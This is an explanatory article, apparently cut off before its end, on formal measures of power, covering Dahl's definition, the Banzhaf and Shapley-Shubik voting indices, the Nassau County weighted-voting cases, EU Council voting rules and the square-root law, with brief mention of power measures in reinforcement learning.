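# Formal measures of power in voting, networks, control theory and reinforcement learning

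## What a measure of power has to specify

A formal measure of power is a rule that gives an actor a number, or at least a place in a ranking, according to how much the actor can affect what happens. Game theorists have devised such measures for voters on committees since the 1940s. Network researchers score positions in networks of contacts or shareholdings. Control engineers work out which states a system's inputs can produce, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards) score situations by what an agent could achieve from them. People have used these measures to compare voting rules for the European Union, to trace who controls a company, and to estimate what someone loses by relying on an AI adviser.

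Formal measures of power often disagree about the same actor. Much of the disagreement comes from choices made before any calculation starts, and most of those choices already appear in a short definition from 1957.

### Dahl's difference

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl compared two people who give orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they do. The other is a policeman who tells cars to turn at a crossing where they would normally go straight on, and they turn. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because they would have kept to the right without the first person's command.

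Dahl turned this contrast into a subtraction. Let A be the actor, w something A may do, B the respondent and x one of B's possible responses. A's power over B is then

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

where P stands for probability, the upright bar for "given that", and M for *Macht*, the German word for power. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, whose chance of reading a certain book over the holidays is 1 in 100. If the professor politely asks Jones to read it, the chance stays at 1 in 100, and M is zero. If the professor threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The professor and the student are the same in both cases, so the number belongs to an act and a response as much as to a person.

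M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always complies and otherwise never would. It can be negative, which Dahl calls negative power, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead. Dahl also required that the act come before the response and that the two people be connected in some way. Timing affects who should be credited with power. Senior staff may immediately obey every new policy a company president announces, but if the head of sales proposed each policy to the president beforehand, the president is the wrong person to credit.

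A figure such as 0.98 gives only the amount of power, which is one part of a full description. Dahl also listed the base of the power, the means of using it and its scope. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia entry, adds the domain, the people over whom the amount is above zero. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued that an adequate measure must also include a cost to each side.

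| Dimension | Meaning | In the case of Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Resources A can draw on | The right to fail a student |
| Means | What A does with them | The threat |
| Scope | Responses A can affect | Reading the book |
| Amount | Change in probability, M | 0.98 |
| Domain | People A can affect | Jones, perhaps the whole class |
| Cost to A | Price of acquiring or using the power | Ill will, a possible complaint |
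| Cost to B | Price of refusing | A failed course |

Cases with the same M can differ in cost. Two employers may each be able to raise the chance that a worker stays late from 0.1 to 0.9, one by asking and the other only by paying triple. Harsanyi argues that their power differs even though the effect is the same.

Nobody has found a neutral way to add up the dimensions, and Dahl doubted that one exists. He could get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought nobody could say who had more power without first deciding how an exam compares with a parking space. Anyone who publishes a single score for power has made such a decision, often by choosing a model with only one type of outcome.

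### Unused power, power over others, and luck

Dahl's subtraction is a poor measure of power that nobody needs to use. Suppose Jones knows that the professor can fail him, so he reads the book before the professor mentions it. The chance of reading without a threat is now 0.99, and M drops to zero even though the professor's power over Jones is at its strongest. *Interpersonal Power* traces this problem of anticipated reactions to Carl Friedrich, who raised it in 1937. Many theorists therefore treat power as a capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Steven Lukes calls it a potentiality that may never become actual. But research consistently finds that people leave some of their potential power unused, so an estimate of capacity can overstate what an actor will do with it.

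A hermit who can build a house and grow food has the power to do a good deal without having power over anyone. A basketball coach who chooses a team's training and line-up has power over the players. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses the coach example, which comes from the philosopher Amy Allen, to show that power over people need not disempower them, since these players consent to it and benefit from it. Theorists disagree about which notion is basic. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) describes one camp that reduces all social power to power over others and another that derives power over others from the power to bring about outcomes.

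A measure can separate a person's influence on her own outcomes from her influence on other people's. In *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) call the first freedom and the second power over others. They look at the set of outcomes a person could produce by stating different preferences while everyone else's stay fixed. When three flatmates pick rooms in a fixed order, the first can have any room, and her choice can also change which room the last one gets. The last flatmate takes the remaining room, so she has no freedom and no power over the others.

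An actor can get what it wants without having power. In Basteck and Lojkine's example, a slave with a benevolent master may live well but control nothing. The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) illustrates his view with two countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will be more satisfied, which makes it luckier but not more powerful. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome.

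Scholars disagree about how far the idea of luck should extend. Keith Dowding, who built on Barry's work, argued that some groups, such as capitalists, are "systematically lucky". Capitalists get favourable policies without having to act, he argued, because elections and short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians by going about their normal business, and that a match between one group's interests and public policy that lasts for generations cannot plausibly be chance. They also point to Scandinavia, where political choices have given capitalists a different amount of power. Their objection applies well beyond capitalism, because any measure that takes other people's wishes as given will count a successful propagandist as merely lucky.

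### A list, a network and a system with states

Nearly all formal measures of power rest on one of three models. The simplest, called a simple game, is a list of the groups of voters that can pass a motion. A unanimous yes must pass the motion, a unanimous no must defeat it, extra yes votes must never turn a win into a loss, and two groups with no member in common cannot both win. For a committee of five under majority rule, the list contains the 16 groups of three or more members. A voter is pivotal if changing that one vote, with the others held fixed, would change the outcome.

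*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) states Barry's distinction as an equation in this model: the probability that a voter gets the result she voted for equals the probability that she gets it and is pivotal, plus luck, which is the probability that she gets it without being pivotal. If each member of the committee of five votes by tossing a fair coin, a given member gets her way with probability 11/16 and is pivotal with probability 6/16, which leaves 5/16 for luck. If the five always agree, she gets her way every time and is never pivotal, so her success is all luck. With coin tosses, a voter's probability of success is always halfway between her probability of being pivotal and 1, which is why many scholars have treated success and decisiveness as the same thing. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only when all patterns of votes are equally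 likely.

A network consists of points and the links between them. The points may be people, companies or nerve cells, and the links may be conversations, shareholdings or synapses. A centrality is a score for a point's position, computed from the pattern of links. The crudest centrality counts a point's links. In a group of five where one person talks to everybody and the other four talk only to that person, the scores are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of such measures, distinguishes centrality, which evaluates structural position, from voting indices, which evaluate how decisive an actor is. A map of contacts contains no rule for reaching decisions, so the person with four contacts may be unable to block any decision.

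Reinforcement learning supplies the richest of the models, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. An agent chooses actions and collects rewards. For a driver crossing a city, the states could be junctions, the actions turns, and the reward an early arrival; jams and closed roads make the next junction uncertain. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. Control theorists use a similar model with states and inputs, but not necessarily rewards. They look for the reachable set, which contains the states an actor can bring the system to with the inputs it controls.

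An MDP also allows some positions to be ranked before any weights are chosen. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a paper on people who rely on AI advice, ranks one position at least as high as another only if it allows every future that the other allows. The best attainable result is then at least as good for any goal. This dominance order leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it can't rank someone rich but housebound against someone poor but mobile, because each has options that the other lacks. To turn the order into a number, an analyst has to add something, such as a weight for each goal. Scores that respect the order can disagree only about the pairs it leaves unranked.

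### Six questions for any measure

1. How does the measure assume that other people behave? Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that a voting measure needs two inputs, the rule and the voters' behaviour. On the committee of five, coin tosses make a member pivotal with probability 3/8. This is the absolute Banzhaf index, and it equals Dahl's M for the effect of her vote on the outcome. Suppose instead that every number of yes votes among the other four, from none to all, is equally likely. Her probability of being pivotal is then 1/5, which is the Shapley-Shubik index. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) derives both indices in this way, as averages over what the other players might want. Basteck and Lojkine use one particular set of preferences for the others, and Oberman assumes the worst: a person's guaranteed value is the best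 result she can secure whatever the other party does.

2. Do goals enter, and whose? An index of a priori power uses the rules alone and ignores what anyone wants. Dahl's M needs a direction for the response, but A's intentions play no part, so the father whose son goes swimming scores below zero whatever he secretly hoped for. Measures on an MDP usually need goals. These may be one person's actual goals or an average over many that she might have had, and Oberman rejects the average because a person has one set of goals and no lottery over them.

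3. Over what horizon? A member who loses every vote this year but appoints next year's members has no power over one meeting and a great deal over twenty. In an MDP the analyst sets the horizon with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 gives roughly ten steps and 0.99 roughly a hundred.

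4. What does zero mean? For Dahl it means that B's response is statistically independent of A's act, and for a voter that she is never pivotal. Oberman requires that an adviser's power be exactly zero when its messages have no causal effect. Scores based on how good an actor's attainable outcomes are can fail such a test. A bystander in a pleasant place may score well without being able to change anything, and Barry's luck is then back inside the number.

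5. Do the scores sum to a fixed total? Shapley-Shubik shares always sum to 1. If the committee of five changes from majority rule to unanimity, each member's share stays at 1/5. The absolute Banzhaf index falls from 3/8 to 1/16 for every member, because a vote now matters only when the other four all say yes. A measure with a fixed total cannot register a loss that everybody suffers at once. Dahl's concept has no fixed total either, as *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) points out against some of his critics.

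6. What data does it need? A voting index needs only the rule and an assumption about behaviour. Dahl's M needs to know what happens when A does nothing, and this is often missing. With James March and David Nasatir, Dahl ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. No systematic record existed of what the senators had done before each vote, so the three men used the recorded votes themselves. Dahl saw the flaw. A "chameleon" who takes no position and always guesses how the majority will vote would come out at the top of the ranking, although in that case it is the Senate that has power over the senator.

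## Nassau County: votes that could never change an outcome

A voting index needs little data beyond the voting rule, which makes it easy to use in an argument about whether a rule is fair. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used one to attack weighted voting, in which some representatives cast more votes than others. One target of his *Rutgers Law Review* article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island, which gave larger towns more votes. Banzhaf argued that three of the board's six members had votes that could never affect a result.

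### Why 21 votes were worth nothing

A course text from the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the usual figures for 1964. The two supervisors from the town of Hempstead had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead had 21, and the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove had 2 each. The total was 115, and a motion needed 58.

Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion. The two Hempstead supervisors had 62 votes together, and either of them had 59 with Oyster Bay. One large member could not pass a motion even with all three small members, because 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 is only 56. A motion therefore passed exactly when at least two of the three large members voted yes.

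North Hempstead would have been pivotal if it could join a group with fewer than 58 votes and bring the total to 58 or more. This could never happen, because a group with at least two large members had already won, and a group with one or none still lost after North Hempstead joined. The same was true of Long Beach and Glen Cove. North Hempstead held 18% of the votes but had no more effect on results than Glen Cove, which held 2 votes. At the same quota, two extra votes for North Hempstead would have given all three small members some power, including Long Beach and Glen Cove, whose own votes would not have changed.

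### Was the quota really 58?

The argument is valid for those numbers, but the real board may have needed more than 58 votes. The New York Court of Appeals recorded in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970) that Hempstead's supervisors could cast 49.6% of the board's vote. With 62 of 115 votes they would have had 53.9%, which would have violated the county charter. Since 1936 the charter had barred any town from casting more than half of the total.

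Both facts fit a total of 125, since 62 is 49.6% of 125 and the largest whole number that does not exceed half of it. The most likely explanation is that the cap cut Hempstead from 72 votes to 62, but the ten lost votes still counted towards the total, so a majority would have been 63. The board's earlier weights of 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 seem to have worked the same way. Textbooks give a majority as 16 out of 30, but it was 19 out of 36 if the votes lost to the cap are included. The court did not list the weights, so 63 is an inference.

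Those five votes matter because they make every member pivotal in some situation. With 63 needed, the two Hempstead supervisors together fall one vote short, and even Glen Cove can make up the difference. One Hempstead supervisor and Oyster Bay have 59 votes together and can win with either North Hempstead or both small cities. The best-known example of voters without power may therefore describe a board on which every member had some power.

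### Two ways to count

Both standard indices start from the same groups. For a voter i on a board of n voters, take every group S of the other voters that loses without i and wins with i. Let η<sub>i</sub> be the number of such groups. Then:

- absolute Banzhaf index: β′<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / 2<sup>n−1</sup>
- normalised Banzhaf index: β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / (η<sub>1</sub> + … + η<sub>n</sub>)
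- Shapley-Shubik index: φ<sub>i</sub> = the sum of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! over the same groups S

Here |S| is the number of voters in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n voters. The term in the last formula is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the absolute Banzhaf index in 1946, in a little-noticed article on the statistics of majority voting. Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965, and the sociologist James Coleman did so again in 1971. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published their index in 1954.

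With 58 votes needed, Oyster Bay is pivotal when exactly one Hempstead supervisor votes yes, whatever the three small members do. This happens in 2 × 8 = 16 of the 32 groups that the other five members can form, so Oyster Bay's absolute index is 16/32. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the six members join a group one at a time, and the second of the three large members to join always completes the majority. Each large member is the second large member to join in 240 of the 720 orderings, so each scores 1/3.

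| Member | Votes | Absolute Banzhaf, 58 needed | Normalised Banzhaf, 58 needed | Shapley-Shubik, 58 needed | Absolute Banzhaf, 63 needed | Normalised Banzhaf, 63 needed | Shapley-Shubik, 63 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (each) | 31 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.469 | 0.278 | 0.283 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.344 | 0.204 | 0.217 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.130 | 0.117 |
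| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

On this board the choice of index hardly matters. The quota matters much more.

### Influence, or a share of a prize

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the indices differ in how they weight groups of different sizes. The Banzhaf index treats each other voter as joining a group by coin toss, so middle-sized groups get most of the weight because they are the most numerous. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every group size as equally likely, so the one group containing all the other voters gets as much weight as all the groups of any one middle size combined.

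Mathematicians have also described each index by its axioms, the properties that no other index shares in full. Both indices satisfy three of them:

- A voter who is never pivotal scores zero.
- If two voters swap roles, they swap scores.
- Suppose a group wins but would lose if any member left. Striking it from the list of winning groups changes each voter's score by an amount that depends only on that group, whatever else is on the list.

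Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that the Shapley-Shubik index is the only index that meets these requirements and whose scores also sum to 1. The absolute Banzhaf index instead gives a bloc formed by two voters the sum of their old scores. On a committee of three under majority rule, each member scores 1/2, and two members who always vote together score 1 because they decide every vote. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, the two members score 1/3 each before merging and 1 as a bloc, so the merger appears to create power. Ehud Lehrer used the merging of two voters in a 1988 characterisation of the Banzhaf index.

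The normalised Banzhaf index divides each score by the total so that the scores sum to 1, but it then no longer satisfies the merging property or the third shared axiom. Like the Shapley-Shubik index, it also doesn't show any loss of power that all members share.

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover connect the indices to two ideas of what a vote is for. In the first, a voter wants to influence the outcome, such as whether the county builds a road that everybody will use. The absolute Banzhaf index measures this influence. In the second, the winners divide a fixed prize, such as a budget, and a voter's power is the share she can expect. The Shapley-Shubik index suits this second idea because its values sum to 1, as shares of a fixed prize must.

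The distinction affects what counts as equality. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) studies rules for two-candidate elections that never produce a tie and favour neither candidate. It proves that such a rule can give all voters the same Banzhaf index for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. No such rule can give them all the same Shapley-Shubik index when the number of voters is 2 or any higher power of two. With 16 voters, some rule therefore gives everyone equal influence, but none gives everyone an equal expected prize.

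### Ten to one or a hundred to one

The United Nations Security Council shows how much the two indices can differ. It has five permanent members and ten elected members. In the usual model, which leaves out abstentions, a resolution needs nine yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

For any one member, the other fourteen can form 16,384 different groups of yes voters. An elected member is pivotal in only 84 of these, the ones with all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. A permanent member is pivotal in 848, the ones with the other four permanent members and at least four elected members.

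| Member | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.0518 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| Elected | 0.0051 | 0.0165 | 0.0019 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 | 105 |

Most of the gap comes from near-unanimous votes. When all fourteen other members support a resolution, or all but one elected member do, a permanent member can still block it, but an elected member could not. Only 11 of the 16,384 groups are like this, so they barely affect the Banzhaf index, but they contribute 0.114 of the permanent member's 0.196 in the Shapley-Shubik index.

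The ratio of 10 suits a diplomat who wants to know how often an elected member's vote could decide a resolution. The ratio of 105 suits someone who thinks of the Council as bargaining over a fixed prize, in which case the ten elected members would together expect less than 2% of it. Because the ratios differ so much, a comparison of permanent and elected members' power is of little use unless the reader knows which index was used.

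### Twenty-six years in court

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took up Banzhaf's idea within two years. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), it considered plans for Washington and Saratoga counties. Washington County proposed one vote for every 279 residents, which gave 2 votes to each of the smallest towns and 39 to the largest, split among three supervisors. The court held that votes in proportion to population were not enough, because under majority rule a legislator with 60% of the votes has all the power and one with 5% may have none. It required each member's share of the decisive votes to roughly match the share of the population that the member represented.

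The court distinguished this power from influence over colleagues. Some legislators persuade others through expertise or wealth, and the judges saw nothing unconstitutional in that. They also ruled out practical experience as evidence, because their test concerned only the power each member had in theory. Counties that wanted weighted voting had to pay for a computer analysis and prove that their plan passed. Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that the burden of proof belonged to those who challenged a plan. Some counties included the calculated voting power in their laws. Livingston County's law for 1970 listed each supervisor's votes and voting power, with 217 votes and a power of 11.011 for the town of Avon.

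Five Nassau County residents filed the first lawsuit in 1968, although some textbooks credit Banzhaf with suing. They won in 1970 because Hempstead had 57% of the people but less than half of the votes, which the court could see without the index.

The county responded in 1972 with weights of 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, and a requirement of 71 votes out of 130. The county executive, Ralph Caso, complained in a veto message that the law would keep the board "without material change". His complaint holds for voting power if the old quota was 63, because the old weights with that quota produce the same winning groups as the new rules.

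The New York Court of Appeals nevertheless upheld the plan in *Franklin v. Krause* (1973). It compared each town's percentage of voting power with its percentage of the population and found a range of 7.3 percentage points, from 3.5 below for North Hempstead to 3.8 above for Glen Cove. Measuring the gap in percentage points understates how much a plan favours small towns. Glen Cove's 5.6% of the power was only 3.8 points above its 1.8% of the population, but it was three times as large. The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 1974. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit treated that dismissal as binding in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984) and let a revised plan stand.

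The revised plan, from 1982, gave the members 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6 votes and required 65 of the 108 to pass a measure. Long Beach had only one more vote than Glen Cove but three times the power, because it was pivotal in three winning groups and Glen Cove in one. For matters that needed two-thirds of the votes, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead had equal power, although Oyster Bay had about 87,000 more people.

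The plan's deeper fault was its assumption that members vote independently. The plaintiffs in the final case said that the two Hempstead supervisors voted together most, if not all, of the time. If they always did, they would in effect be one member with 58 votes, who would need seven more to win. Oyster Bay, North Hempstead or Long Beach could each supply those alone. Glen Cove, with only six votes, would never be pivotal and so would have no power, although the official calculation gave it 1.9%.

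The choice between the absolute and normalised index also matters when measuring the bloc's power. Counted separately, the Hempstead supervisors have absolute scores of 15/32 and 13/32, which add up to the bloc's score of 14/16. But their combined normalised share rises from 54% to 70% when they are counted as a bloc, because the other members are then pivotal less often. The county added the two supervisors' separate normalised shares. Banzhaf correctly objected that Hempstead's power was more than such a sum, though this holds only for the normalised index.

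By then the US Supreme Court had rejected the index in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). New York City had used it to defend a board that gave each of the five boroughs one vote, although Brooklyn had about six times as many people as Staten Island, and gave three citywide officials two votes each. The justices found the method too theoretical because it did not examine how the board worked from day to day. In 1967, the state court had required a theoretical test that excluded practical experience.

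In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York struck down Nassau's system. Judge Spatt found the calculations incomprehensible to most citizens. He also compared the number of residents per supervisor and found a range of 156% around the average, but that test ignores the weights and would fail almost any weighted board with towns of very different sizes. Banzhaf had written to the court in 1991. He thought that the county had misapplied his index and that the plaintiffs were right to call the plan unconstitutional, but for the wrong reasons. According to Nassau County's own history, the judge then had the board appoint a 17-member commission to propose a new legislative body.

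Weighted voting could not resolve the dispute, because it can't give a town with 56% of the people 56% of the power when the town's supervisors vote together. Under a simple majority, they control every decision. A higher quota removes that control, but then the representatives of most of the county's residents can't pass a motion alone.

### How hard the indices are to compute

The judges in 1967 worried about the cost of computer analysis. With six members, a clerk could check all 64 groups by hand. But each extra voter doubles the number of groups, and the number of orderings grows even faster. Fifteen voters can form 32,768 groups and about 1.3 trillion orderings.

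No known method is fast in every case. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that computing either index is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. But those proofs allow voters to have enormous weights. When the quota is moderate, a program can count vote totals without listing the groups.

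The method turns each voter with w votes into the expression 1 + x<sup>w</sup>, where 1 stands for a no and x<sup>w</sup> for a yes. Multiplying these expressions gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of x<sup>t</sup> is the number of groups with exactly t votes. For North Hempstead in 1964, the other five members give

(1 + x<sup>31</sup>)<sup>2</sup> (1 + x<sup>28</sup>) (1 + x<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

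With 58 votes needed, North Hempstead is pivotal when the other members of a coalition have between 37 and 57 votes. The exponents in the expanded product all lie in the ranges 0–4, 28–35, 59–66 and 90–94. None falls between 37 and 57, so North Hempstead's index is zero.

For n voters and a quota of q, the best earlier methods took time proportional to nq to compute every voter's Banzhaf index and n<sup>2</sup>q to compute every voter's Shapley-Shubik index. Kakimura and Terai reduce these to n + q log q and nq log q. They multiply the expressions for all voters once, using the fast Fourier transform (a quick way to multiply long polynomials), and then divide out one voter at a time. With 1,000 voters and a quota of one million, the Banzhaf calculation falls from about a billion steps to about 20 million, ignoring constant factors. Their formula divides by 2<sup>n</sup> where the usual one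 divides by 2<sup>n−1</sup>, so their Banzhaf scores are half the probability that a voter is pivotal.

Banzhaf indices are still hard to compute exactly when the quota is very large, as in companies with billions of shares. Sampling 10,000 random groups of voters usually gives a voter's absolute Banzhaf index to within 0.01. That is accurate enough for a Hempstead supervisor but useless for an elected member of the Security Council, whose index is about 0.005.

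## The Council of the European Union: power on paper and in practice

New York's courts used a power index to judge whether a voting rule was fair. Researchers studying the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on EU laws, have argued for decades about a separate question, which is whether a member with a high index gets its way more often.

### Luxembourg's single vote

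The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (1957) set up the EU's predecessor with six members. In the Council, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg was never pivotal in such a vote. It would have been pivotal only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, but the other members had 4 or 2 votes each, so their total was always even. The absolute Banzhaf index is 10/32 for each large member, 6/32 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg. According to Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, Brams and Affuso probably gave the first academic demonstration of Luxembourg's lack of voting power in 1976.

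Under the same treaty, Luxembourg had zero power only when the Council voted yes or no on the Commission's text. When a decision did not require a Commission proposal, the 12 votes had to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth member, which could be Luxembourg. The Council also needed unanimity to amend a Commission proposal, so Luxembourg could veto any amendment.

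Luxembourg's position improved when the Community grew. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council* lists the votes for each enlargement. In 1973 Luxembourg had 2 votes out of 58, a smaller share than before, but a majority now took 41 votes and the four largest members had 40, so Luxembourg could supply the missing vote. *Voting in the European Union* points out that after Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg had as much power as Denmark or Ireland, although they had 3 votes each. The quota was 45, and the other seven members all had 5 or 10 votes, so the three small states mattered only when 40 of the others' votes were in favour. Any two of the three could then provide the last five.

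### The rule since 2014

About 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's page *Qualified majority* (last reviewed in February 2026). At least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, must vote yes, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, and an abstention counts as a no.

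Because of the four-state condition, Germany, France and Italy can't stop a law by themselves, although they have 47% of the population. Researchers usually leave this condition out of their calculations. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) reports that it affects only about 21 of the 134 million possible groups of states, so it hardly changes a power index, even though it evidently matters a great deal to those three governments.

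Kovács and colleagues calculated both indices for the 27 members that remained after Brexit, using 2023 populations. All figures are percentages.

| State | Population | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81 | 12.21 | 18.14 |
| France | 15.18 | 10.08 | 13.60 |
| Spain | 10.72 | 7.69 | 9.27 |
| Poland | 8.20 | 6.21 | 6.64 |
| Netherlands | 3.97 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| Belgium | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.62 |
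| Denmark | 1.32 | 2.39 | 1.70 |
| Luxembourg | 0.15 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 1.74 | 0.83 |

Germany has 7 times Malta's power on the Banzhaf index and 22 times on the Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf index treats each state as equally likely to vote yes or no, so on average 13 of the other 26 states vote yes. This is close to the 15-state threshold, where Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. The Shapley-Shubik index puts more weight on larger groups of states voting yes, in which enough states have already agreed and only population can still decide the result.

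The two indices can rank voters differently. Kovács and colleagues find that if the Visegrád countries (Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia) always voted together, their bloc would have more power than Germany on the Banzhaf index but less on the Shapley-Shubik index. The bloc has four states and 14% of the population, while Germany is one state with 19%, so neither can replace the other in every winning group. On a board like Nassau County's, where each member has a single weight, both indices always produce the same ranking.

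Neither set of shares measures how easily the Council can act. Petróczy and Csató find that only 13.2% of possible groups of states can pass a proposal. In 2023 a Franco-German working group suggested thresholds of 60% for both states and population, which would reduce the figure to 8.4%. Requiring 14 states and 61% of the population would raise it to 20.8%, without changing any state's Shapley-Shubik share by more than 3.5% of its present value.

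### The square-root law

Ministers vote on behalf of citizens, and Lionel Penrose asked how much power each country should have if all citizens are to have the same influence. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the derivation. Suppose a country has n = 2k + 1 citizens, who decide by majority how their minister will vote. One citizen is pivotal if the other 2k split evenly. With coin tosses, the probability of this is

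(2k)! / (k! k!) × 1/2<sup>2k</sup> ≈ √(2 / (πn))

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials. In a country of one million voters the probability is about 1 in 1,250, and in a country of 100 million it is about 1 in 12,500. To decide an EU vote, a citizen must be pivotal at home while the country is pivotal in the Council, so the citizen's power is √(2/(πn)) times the country's absolute Banzhaf index. Citizens of all countries have equal power if each country's index is proportional to √n. A country with 100 times as many people as another should therefore have 10 times the power in the Council.

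Giving countries votes in proportion to √n does not quite achieve this, because power is rarely proportional to votes. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków found that the right quota almost removes the discrepancy. If w<sub>i</sub> is country i's share of the votes, the quota is

q = ½ (1 + √(w<sub>1</sub>² + … + w<sub>n</sub>²))

where n is now the number of countries. When countries toss coins, the total yes vote averages one half, and this quota lies one standard deviation above that average. The bell curve of possible totals is almost straight at that point, so a country with twice the votes is pivotal almost exactly twice as often. With the populations used above, the quota comes to 61.6%.

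This combination of square-root weights and a calculated quota is called the "Jagiellonian compromise". Poland proposed it in 2007, during the negotiations on the Lisbon Treaty, and stood to gain from it. On the Banzhaf index, with today's populations, it would give Poland about two-thirds of Germany's power, compared with half under the present rule. The governments chose the double majority of states and population instead. Compared with the square-root law, that rule favours the largest and smallest states over those in between. Germany has 12.2% of the power instead of 10.1%, and Malta has 1.7% instead of 0.8%, while Belgium has 3.1% instead of 3.8%.

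### What Straffin's two voters have in common

Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that each index corresponds to a simple model of how people vote. In both models, voter i votes yes with some probability p<sub>i</sub>.

Under independence, each p<sub>i</sub> is a separate random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Since the average is one half, each voter in effect tosses a fair coin, which gives the absolute Banzhaf index.

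Under homogeneity, all voters share the same p, and only that one number is random. A popular proposal has a p near 1 and a hopeless one a p near 0. The probability that exactly the s members of a group S vote yes, out of the n − 1 other voters, is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> p<sup>s</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−1−s</sup> dp = s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!

This is the weight that the Shapley-Shubik formula gives to S, so a voter's probability of being pivotal is now the Shapley-Shubik index. In the Council of 1958, a Commission proposal would pass 22% of the time under independence and 35% under homogeneity, because a shared p makes broad agreement more common.

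Petróczy and Csató prefer the Shapley-Shubik index for the Council because they think governments tend to like the same proposals. Their choice also changes what counts as fair. Napel describes a model by Kurz, Maaser and Napel in which opinions lie on a scale, such as from left to right, and people in the same country tend to think alike. Each minister adopts the position of the country's median citizen. For citizens to have equal influence in this model, a country's Shapley-Shubik index must be proportional to its population, not to the square root of its population. By this standard Germany has slightly too little power, with 18.1% of the power and 18.8% of the people, whereas by the square-root law it had too much.

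### Elections that do not look like coin tosses

Data can help choose between these standards. If citizens tossed coins, large electorates would nearly always produce very close results. With a million voters, the winning side would rarely get more than 50.1%. The typical margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink in proportion to n<sup>−0.5</sup>, where n is the number of voters.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) looked for this pattern in state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16. They found similarly weak relationships in elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Large electorates are only slightly more likely to have close elections than small ones.

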